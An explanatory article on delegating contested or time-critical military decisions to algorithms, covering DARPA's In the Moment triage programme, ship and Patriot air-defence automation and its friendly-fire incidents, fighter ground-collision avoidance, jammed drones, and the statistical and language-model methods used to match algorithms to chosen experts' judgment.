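# Algorithms that make or take over military decisions when commanders disagree or lack time

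## What does it mean to hand a contested military decision to an algorithm?

An algorithmic decision-maker is software that chooses an action itself, whereas most software only gives information to the person who chooses. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew can. Since 2022, researchers have also been trying to build algorithms for choices on which experienced officers or doctors disagree. The clearest attempt is In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. The programme started with battlefield medicine. More broadly, the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the ten that Congress's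 auditors examined include tools to identify targets and to improve tactical decisions.

A medic hours from a hospital might have two wounded soldiers and only one unit of blood. Two equally experienced surgeons could agree on the odds, make no error of medicine or arithmetic, and still disagree about who should get it. Suppose the first soldier will die without the blood and has a 40 per cent chance of surviving with it, while the second has a 50 per cent chance without it and an 80 per cent chance with it. One surgeon would give the blood to the first soldier because that produces the most expected survivors, 0.9 (0.4 + 0.5) against 0.8 if the second soldier gets it. The other would give it to the second soldier because her priority is not to lose both men. If the two men's fates are independent, the chance that at least one lives is 80 per cent with her choice and 70 per cent with her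 colleague's.

The medic has to triage, which means sorting casualties and deciding whom to treat first, given the tactical situation, the mission and the available supplies. Official guidance does not settle which soldier that should be. U.S. Marine Corps training material lists three principles: do the greatest good for the greatest number, use resources efficiently, and return people to duty as soon as possible. If the second soldier is also more likely to fight again, the third principle supports treating him first, while the first principle supports treating the other man first if it means maximising expected survivors. The material also says the most capable and experienced provider available should do the sorting, which is sensible but doesn't help when two such providers disagree.

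### Disagreement and lack of time

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research bids, defines difficult decisions as those in which trusted decision-makers often disagree and "no right answer exists". The definition also includes uncertain facts, limited time and supplies, and conflicting values, all of which make the choice harder. In April 2026, the contractor CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA award for work on almost the same class of decisions, again with scarce time, scarce resources and disagreement among decision-makers.

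"No right answer exists" is a strong claim, and disagreement alone does not prove it. If the surgeons had disagreed about the odds, one of them might have been wrong, and hospital records might have helped show which, though only partly, because nobody observes how the soldier who went without blood would have done with it. In the example, however, they agree on the odds and disagree about what to secure, which no record of outcomes can settle. A contested decision is therefore one on which trusted, competent experts differ and for which no *agreed* right answer exists. This definition leaves open whether a philosopher could find the correct answer, but the lack of agreement is already a problem for the engineer.

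Contested military decisions lack ground truth, the agreed correct answers that engineers normally use to train and test an algorithm. A program can learn to recognise objects from labelled photographs because people agree on what a picture of a dog shows. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) contrasts military decisions with those of self-driving cars. Traffic signs and the rules of the road stay the same, so a developer can fix values for risk in the simulator that trains the car. Matt Turek, who then managed the programme, argued that fixed values would fail in combat because the commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next.

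Lack of time is an older reason to delegate than disagreement. The Department of Defense directive that governed American autonomous weapons before 2023 allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though not people, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases and vehicles. The crew of a ship under missile attack agrees that the missile should be stopped, but would work out the right response too late.

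The medic can have this problem too. Suppose both surgeons would give the blood to the second soldier, but the radio is dead and the medic, who isn't a surgeon, has one minute to decide. An algorithm that gives the surgeons' answer in a second solves the problem. Engineers can test it in advance by giving old cases to surgeons who have plenty of time and counting how often the algorithm's answers match theirs.

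An algorithm is just as fast when experts disagree, but engineers can no longer judge it by counting its correct answers. Suppose they collect 100 cases in which two surgeons each choose between two soldiers, and the surgeons agree on 60 and split on 40. An algorithm that gets the 60 agreed cases right will match exactly one surgeon in each of the other 40, whichever soldier it selects. Its average agreement with the surgeons is therefore 80 per cent whether it always sides with the first surgeon, always sides with the second, or picks at random. The score gives no information about the disputed cases, which are the ones the army wanted help with. A third surgeon could break each tie to produce a label, but that label would mark a trusted expert as mistaken when she had made no mistake. DARPA avoided this problem by scoring an algorithm on how closely it resembled chosen experts instead of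 on correct answers.

In practice, disagreement and lack of time tend to occur together, and DARPA's definition lists time pressure among the things that make a contested decision hard. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the experts would agree if they had a day. If they would, the problem is lack of time, and a fast, well-tested algorithm is a remedy. If they would still disagree, the deadline explains why someone or something must act now, but it is no reason to favour one soldier over the other. A force that buys a system for its speed can therefore end up using it to settle disagreements without having intended to.

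### Four arrangements

Delegation means giving an algorithm authority over a defined class of cases before they arise. The amount of authority varies widely. The medic's tablet, for example, could work in at least four ways.

The algorithm could advise, with the tablet displaying the odds and a recommendation while the medic decides who gets the blood. Most medical software is intended by its developers to work this way. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes software for assessing casualties, with field trials in a DARPA triage competition. Its developers say they will put safeguards first so that it remains "a supportive tool for expert responders". Commanders are getting advisory software too, including the tool covered in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026).

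An algorithm could act unless someone vetoes its decision. For example, a medic's tablet could announce its choice and then start a pump unless the medic presses stop within a ten-second veto window. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. The same drone can thus work under either arrangement, and whoever writes the operating procedure chooses which.

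The algorithm could take over when a condition is met. For example, the medic decides, but if a minute passes without a decision, the tablet does. Some American fighter aircraft already carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and warns the pilot when a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere, and the third was to prevent collisions, an order that suggests pilots would tolerate little interference.

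The only problem here is lack of time. A pilot would want the same outcome whether conscious or not, so testers could count successes, and they recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Even if the medic's tablet used exactly the same mechanism, including the countdown, testers would have no comparable successes to count in the contested cases.

An algorithm can take over a decision because a radio link is lost, not only because time is short. In these cases, practice may already go further than older policy allowed. The Pentagon's pre-2023 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets on their own when communications failed. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a claim from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones did roughly the opposite, using onboard AI to identify and attack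 targets after losing their link. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, so it deserves some caution.

Finally, the algorithm could decide alone within limits that people set beforehand. These limits, called its operating envelope, define the places, times, targets and actions for which it has authority. The Israeli Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one. For the medic, the envelope might cover allocating blood between soldiers of the same unit when no doctor is within reach.

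In the Moment aimed at this last arrangement from the start. Its announcement ruled out any approach that needed a human to approve or supervise difficult decisions, either in the programme's tests or in later use. It also described two uses, which bidders were not to build directly. In one, soldiers with little medical training would carry an algorithm modelled on a group of trusted experts. In the other, the commander of a field hospital would tune an algorithm to her own judgment and then let it run. Two years later, DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) still described the aim as algorithms that people trust to decide independently.

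### In, on and off the loop

Military writers usually sort these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, as when an algorithm only gives advice. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an action, as when a person holds a veto. With the human *off* the loop, nobody takes part in the individual decision, as when an algorithm decides alone within limits. Take-over doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the pilot is flying the aircraft until the system acts and may be unconscious for a few seconds afterwards.

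The Pentagon's terms correspond only roughly to "in the loop" and "on the loop". Just Security pairs the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones. But a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, so the operator need not approve each shot. Suppose a commander approves a strike by a swarm of drones on such a formation, and twenty minutes later the tanks have scattered. The current policy does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The official definition of autonomous weapons also includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons can select and engage targets without further input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

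Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop terms. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) points out that American policy has never required a human in the loop for tactical uses of force. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. He imagines a missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. People still authorise the attack and fire the weapon, as they do with the guided missiles that air forces already use, but talk of a loop suggests continuous supervision that never existed.

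Horowitz is right about missiles. His argument works best where the person giving authority can describe the permitted action in advance, and he says that autonomy is easier to envisage in "cleaner" surroundings and against ships or aircraft. A commander can authorise attacks on enemy bombers without taking sides in a dispute about what a bomber is. But whoever authorises the medic's tablet must also authorise a way of weighing one soldier's chances against another's, and the two surgeons would approve different ways. The loop terms are therefore still useful for describing when a human can intervene, but they don't show whose judgment the machine applies. The official vocabulary may change anyway, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

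### Decisions as the end of a process

Military staffs reach decisions through a process, not in the single moment that the discussion so far has assumed. An article in E-International Relations (2022) illustrates this process with an example from US Army and Marine Corps doctrine. While planning an operation, a staff prepares several courses of action, which are military plans for a given situation. It also marks decision points, which are when and where it expects the commander to choose among those plans. A table called a decision support matrix then links possible events to responses, so the plan already contains the relevant decision if one of those events happens.

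Commanders were settling choices in advance long before they had software to carry them out, and some scholars of command have complained that fixed decision points make commanders inflexible. Software can influence a decision well before the commander makes it, by sorting incoming reports, estimating whether a decision point is near, and proposing or ranking courses of action. A commander who chooses only from the program's list may never consider an option it left out.

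In the medic's case, an algorithm can determine who gets the blood even if it only advises and a human approves the action. Suppose the tablet's sensors and software put the first soldier's chance of survival with blood at 25 per cent, where a careful examination would have found 40. On that estimate, giving him the blood yields 0.75 expected survivors, against 0.8 for giving it to the second soldier, and a 62.5 per cent chance that at least one man lives, against 80. Both surgeons would now choose the second soldier. The medic, who has a minute and may also be inclined to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), sees no dilemma.

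## Where do machines already decide because people are too slow?

On warships, machines decide because some missiles arrive faster than a crew can respond. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. If a ship's radar stands 15 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 25 km away. The missile then arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

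In that time the crew has to notice the new track, decide that it is a real object, work out where it is heading, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon, get permission and fire. The interceptor also needs time to reach its target. Suppose it averages 1,000 metres per second and the captain wants to hit the attacker 10 km out, to leave room for another try. The crew must then fire within 40 seconds of first seeing the slower missile, or in less than 7 seconds for the faster one. A practised crew might manage 40 seconds for a single missile, but nobody can complete all those steps in 7, especially with several missiles coming in at once.

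### Automatic modes on ships

Phalanx, an American gun with its own radars, is a ship's last defence against missiles. The crew chooses beforehand whether the gun works automatically and sets the limits, mainly on speed and course, that define a threat. In automatic mode, the computer checks each object the search radar finds against those limits. If the object qualifies, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires. This radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can correct the gun's aim until the threat is gone.

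A sailor can order the gun to hold fire, but has hardly any time to do so. If the gun can hit a missile only within the last 1.5 km, it has 5 seconds to hit the slower missile and less than 2 to hit the faster one. In practice, people make the decision to fire when they switch the gun to automatic.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and many destroyers, covers a far larger area and gives the crew more choices. The crew enters rules, called doctrine by the Navy, in advance. A rule might apply to any track with a certain identity, speed and altitude inside a certain area, and might make the system alert an operator, recommend an engagement or fire without a further order. Operators can switch rules on and off or break off an engagement. A captain can therefore insist on approving every shot in a crowded strait, then activate automatic firing when he expects a salvo on the open sea.

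### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the computer does.

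The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army's first guidance was not to use automatic mode. But engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for an operator to take part in each, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the mode more than it should have after the war.

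During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado, which a Patriot missile battery shot down as it returned to base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the loss to a long chain of faults. Patriot classified missiles by how they flew and whether they answered a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad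 enough to cover models from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft didn't answer the challenge, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could have used a second set of identification codes, but nobody had loaded them.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. People decided to launch, and US Central Command concluded that they had followed existing procedures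 and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley recounts that after that, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot could fire. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made them ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

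The error rate behind these two losses looks tiny as a share of flights but alarming as a share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those weeks, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights, which a test report could present as an excellent result. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that American batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the shots.

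The Army had warning from earlier tests that Patriot misclassified tracks, but it never addressed the problem in training or procedures, according to Hawley's 2007 report. An Army briefing after the incidents recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even to defend themselves. This protected aircraft, but units often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, though luckily no more came.

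### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had the right data, but the crew misread it. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the system's recordings.

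The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator selected the new track and challenged it electronically. But for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment set to receive replies from the area around the airport, while the airliner flew towards the ship. During that time he received a code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification even though one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

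The airliner kept climbing, and the captain received correct altitude reports until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the same figures on his own console. The large display the captain was watching couldn't show altitude. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but let it pass that point, then decided to shoot when it was about 10 miles away. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

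About 3 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the captain first learned of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an attack was coming, he unconsciously changed new information to fit that belief.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired had he relied only on the data in the system. This is a weak argument for letting Aegis decide. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and the crew had marked the track "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. An automatic rule to fire on any such track that came within 10 miles would have killed the same passengers. The correct altitude would have saved them only if the rule had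 taken climbing into account.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered, even though they had the recordings and far more than four minutes to consider the question. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height. Both men accepted the captain's decision to fire.

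Such mistakes still happen despite better radars. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed jet survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group with missiles and drones. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the group's first sign of serious trouble came when a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track mistaken for an enemy cruise missile. Navy investigators blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

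### Taking control from a pilot

The ground-collision system on American fighters has a much cleaner record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* officially credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. One of the pilots saved was a trainee who had passed out in an F-16 under heavy acceleration. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's visit to the squadron that had tested the system.

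Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, which is an estimate rather than a count of crashes prevented. According to Air Force Safety Center figures in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s now have the system.

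Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that took control whenever they flew low would be useless. The designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system kept unwanted activations rare by making it wait. According to Air Combat Command, it activates only when a collision would otherwise happen, which can be very late in a dive. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height during a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, not counting the time needed to roll upright. If the computer acted five seconds earlier than it had to, it would take over at about 830 metres, where a pilot attacking a target might still have good reason to be diving. At 210 metres, any pilot who was awake and had seen the ground would already be pulling up.

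The system's first save fits this description. Its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing run at "the very last possible second". According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override the system, which matters if the stored map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong. An unconscious pilot can't do this, but also has no plan for the system to disrupt.

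### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, machines take over mainly because jamming cuts the operator off. The operator of a small attack drone normally steers by live video, and jamming is often worst near the target, where steering matters most. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a vehicle on the screen and software on the drone finds the same shape in each camera image and steers towards it. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 25 metres per second, the software flies the last 20 seconds alone. A person still chooses the target, as with older guided missiles.

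According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, autonomy in the Ukraine war is mostly used for terminal guidance, flying through jamming and avoiding collisions, and full autonomy remains rare. Some of what looks like autonomy is remote control. For example, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025, but operators controlled them from safe places.

The same article describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The problem is similar to the ship's because many uncrewed targets arrive together, and waiting for approval could let some of them reach people on the ground. The article gives no record of how often the Octopus has worked or what it has hit by mistake.

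Claims that drones choose new targets after losing their link are harder to assess. One is the Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones. Another, from 2025, is a statement by Ukraine's military intelligence that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, but the agency was describing an enemy's weapon. Neither claim included a count of wrong targets. Such a count would be difficult to make, because a jammed attack drone can't send back its last images and, if it works as intended, its explosion destroys anything it recorded. The investigators of the Vincennes had second-by-second recordings of what the ship's consoles showed.

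### What the successes have in common

The successful systems have narrow tasks. Phalanx looks for fast objects heading for its own ship, and the ground-collision system looks for ground in the aircraft's path. Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles but poorly when aircraft were involved, even though the equipment and crews were the same.

People also agree on what these systems are for. Nobody disputed that the two Patriot shootdowns were mistakes, so investigators could count them, trace each one to a fault and recommend a repair, such as narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles or a cockpit warning when a transponder fails.

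The medic's tablet could have a task just as narrow, and engineers could measure part of its error by checking its survival estimates against past patients. But it lacks an agreed aim. Engineers could copy the collision system's late trigger, so that the tablet acted only when further delay would cause a death. The collision system can wait until the last moment because its response, to climb, is already settled. With the tablet, someone would still have to decide which surgeon it should follow.

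## How is an algorithm built to decide as a chosen expert would?

Once an army has chosen which surgeon the medic's tablet should follow, engineers have to turn her judgment into software. They can't ask her about every possible casualty, so they must use her answers to a limited number of questions to predict her choices in new cases. In the Moment does this by measuring a person's general tendencies in making decisions, such as aversion to risk, and building an algorithm with the same tendencies.

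### The programme's structure

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Measurement teams find out how trusted people make decisions, and design the score that compares an algorithm with those people. Algorithm teams build software that can match the decisions of a given person or group. An evaluation team tests the scores and the algorithms, and is not allowed to hold a contract to build either. A policy team advises on military rules and ethics and drafts a procedure for certifying the algorithms.

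The plan had two phases, one for each use DARPA had in mind. Phase 1 was to last 24 months and deal with small units far from a hospital. The algorithm would match a group of trusted experts, so that novice medics could draw on their judgment in the field. Phase 2 was to last 18 months and deal with mass-casualty events, where the algorithm would match one person, such as the commander of a field hospital. Because no human would approve or supervise the difficult decisions, the algorithm had to be fully tuned beforehand through a series of questions and answers with the commander.

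The experts did not have to agree. DARPA expected a pool of only three to five people and wanted the algorithm to match the largest cluster of experts with similar attributes. In a pool of five, that cluster might contain two or three people, so an algorithm could pass while deciding quite differently from the rest. Matching a single commander is technically harder because one person's choices usually vary less than a group's, which gives the algorithm a narrower range of choices to match.

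DARPA's main test of success was whether other professionals would delegate decisions to the algorithm. Triage staff would see sets of decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. In Phase 1, DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to an unaligned version 60 per cent of the time. For Phase 2, the call for bids gives the target as 85 per cent in a table and 80 per cent in the text. DARPA calls the demonstrations at the end of each phase Kobayashi Maru events, after the unwinnable training exercise in Star Trek.

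The phase that began in April 2025 extended the work to cyber defence, which was not one of the two domains in the original call. There too, two good analysts could agree on the facts and still choose differently. After finding an intruder on a hospital's network, one might disconnect the network at once, which would also cut doctors off from patient records, while the other might watch for another hour to learn how far the intruder has got. The experiments described below used triage and a few civilian tasks, so they don't show how well the method works in cyber defence.

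### From answers to a profile

The measurement starts with probes, which are questions that force a choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by one of the programme's teams. In a typical probe, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five actions. The team concentrated on two attributes, a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to function well afterwards. Each answer gets a number for how strongly it expresses the attribute.

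A good probe has to separate people who differ on the attribute. On this team's definition, someone with a strong preference for saving the most lives favours whatever treatment produces the most survivors, while someone with a weak preference treats the worst injured first. The medic's unit of blood would be a poor probe for this attribute because people at both extremes would give it to the first soldier, who is worse injured and whose treatment also produces the most expected survivors. The same case works well as a probe for risk aversion, since giving the blood to the second soldier means fewer expected survivors but a smaller chance of losing both men.

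A simple way to set the algorithm's target is to average a person's answers into a single number. When Cohn and colleagues tried single-number targets in an early internal test, the alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale that went up to 1, even for algorithms they had designed to make decisions that matched the target perfectly.

Scoring an algorithm against an expert's average can fail to distinguish a good match from a poor one. Suppose every probe offers one option that scores 0.2 and another that scores 1.0, and a medic picks each half the time. Her average, 0.6, is the target. If the alignment score is 1 minus the distance between an answer and the target, both options earn 0.6, because each is 0.4 away. An algorithm that copied all her answers would therefore get the same alignment score as one that always picked the 1.0 option.

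The team therefore replaced the single number with a distribution, which records how often a person gives each kind of answer. A handful of answers leaves gaps in a distribution, so the researchers filled them by kernel density estimation. This method puts a small curve, usually bell-shaped, over each answer and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the score of answer i, K is the shape of the curve and h is its width. The result is high where the person's answers cluster and low where she gave few.

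Smoothing fills gaps but adds no information about the person. The team's preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario. Suppose a medic would pick option A in 80 per cent of all possible probes. If she answers only six, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that she picks A in half or fewer and so appears not to favour it. With 30 probes, that chance is less than 1 in 4,000.

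In practice the team used far fewer probes. A trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics had about 12 probes per attribute, which Cohn and colleagues judged too few for a detailed profile. Yet the next study used scenarios with only six probes each. DARPA had capped the total at hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a domain. If each attribute needs its own 30 to 50 probes, a profile of six attributes would take 180 to 300 questions. A hospital commander might answer that many once, but probably not every time her unit's mission changed.

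### From two profiles to a score

To compare a person's profile with an algorithm's, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the algorithm's and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m)

and p and m are the probabilities that P and M give to each answer. D measures how badly the average distribution describes one of the originals. If P and Q are identical, so is their average, and the divergence is zero. If they never give the same answer, the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

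If a medic picks option A in 80 per cent of probes and an algorithm picks it in 50 per cent, the average is 65 per cent. For the medic, D is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or about 0.078. For the algorithm, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35), or about 0.068. The divergence is the average of these two values, about 0.073 bits.

A divergence of zero means perfect agreement, so the scale has to be reversed to give an alignment score on which 1 is best. Subtracting the divergence from 1 would give this algorithm a score of 0.93. Statisticians often take the square root of the divergence first, because the result behaves like an ordinary distance, and that would give 0.73. Cohn and colleagues do not state which conversion they used, and DARPA described the range from 0 to 1 as only "notional". Both conversions rank algorithms in the same order. But if algorithms needed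 a score of at least 0.9 to be fielded, this one would pass under the first conversion, even though it picks option A only half the time, and fail under the second.

The divergence also depends on the width of the smoothing curves. Suppose all of one medic's answers score 0.3 and all of her colleague's score 0.7. With bell curves that have a standard deviation of 0.05, the two profiles barely overlap and the divergence is almost 1 bit. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same answers give a divergence of about 0.16 bits (if the curves can run past the ends of the scale). A certifying body would therefore have to standardize the conversion and the smoothing before setting a pass mark.

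A more serious weakness is that pooling the answers discards which answer belonged to which probe. Suppose an algorithm reversed every answer given by the medic who picks each kind of option half the time. It would also pick each kind half the time, so its divergence from her would be zero, a perfect score, even though the two never made the same choice. DARPA set a stricter requirement, that an algorithm show the same attributes as the trusted humans *in the same contexts*. Counting how often the two pick the same option on the same probe would expose the problem and require no new data, because people and algorithms answer the same probes.

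The team later developed a method that makes more use of the individual probes. A large group answers both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios. The researchers use the answers to estimate how likely someone with a given level of an attribute is to choose each option on each probe. They then find the level that best explains a new person's choices. Experts no longer have to assign a fixed value to each answer, and a choice that nearly everybody makes has little effect on the score. When the researchers rescored their last study this way, the scores predicted people's trust better, though they had already seen the data when they devised the method.

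### Language models that follow a target

The measurement teams pass a target to the algorithm teams, which have used two main methods. One uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) gave such models a triage scenario and an instruction describing a high or low level of an attribute, then asked them to choose.

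Language models often lean towards one answer even when an instruction favours another, and their answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers therefore asked the model each question five times with the wanted instruction and five times with its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the tablet is meant to be risk-averse. Told to avoid risk, the model gives the blood to the first soldier three times and to the second soldier twice. Told to seek risk, it picks the first soldier all five times. A majority vote under the wanted instruction would choose the first soldier. After the subtraction, he has −2 votes and the second soldier has 2, so the method chooses the second soldier because the instruction to avoid risk made the model more likely to pick him.

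Hu and colleagues tested this on 62 written triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and the tendency to stick to protocol. The best model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. It matched the target about half the time with no instruction, but with one it matched high targets 80 per cent of the time and low ones 76 per cent. The voting scheme raised these figures to 83 and 86 per cent. Another model, Falcon, did no better than chance even with voting.

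These figures measure how often the model chose the option that the scenario writers had labelled as matching an attribute, not how often it predicted an expert's decision. The writers designed the labels to be obvious to anyone who understood the attribute. This gave the test a ground truth, but only by replacing the contested question of which casualty to treat with the easier one of which option a very fair or very cautious person would choose. A model that passes can follow an instruction to be cautious, but how cautious a particular surgeon is has to be worked out from her answers to the probes.

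Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, also reported "frequent alignment errors" in the labels of the 62 cases, then revised them and expanded the set to 200 human-checked cases. When GPT-4 chose directly from the scenario, it matched high targets in 85.5 per cent of cases and low targets in 14.5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, the same as for random choice, but this is misleading because GPT-4 usually chose the fair, cautious or otherwise "high" option, whichever target the researchers scored it against.

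Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by making the model work in steps. It lists the possible actions and the relevant facts, then weighs each fact according to the target and drops the trivial ones. If the target is fairness, for example, the model should drop a patient's social status but keep the severity of the injury. It then adds up the remaining weights and picks the action with the highest total. With the later GPT-4o, the method matched 90.5 per cent of high targets and 68 per cent of low ones, so it was still much worse at imitating people with weak preferences.

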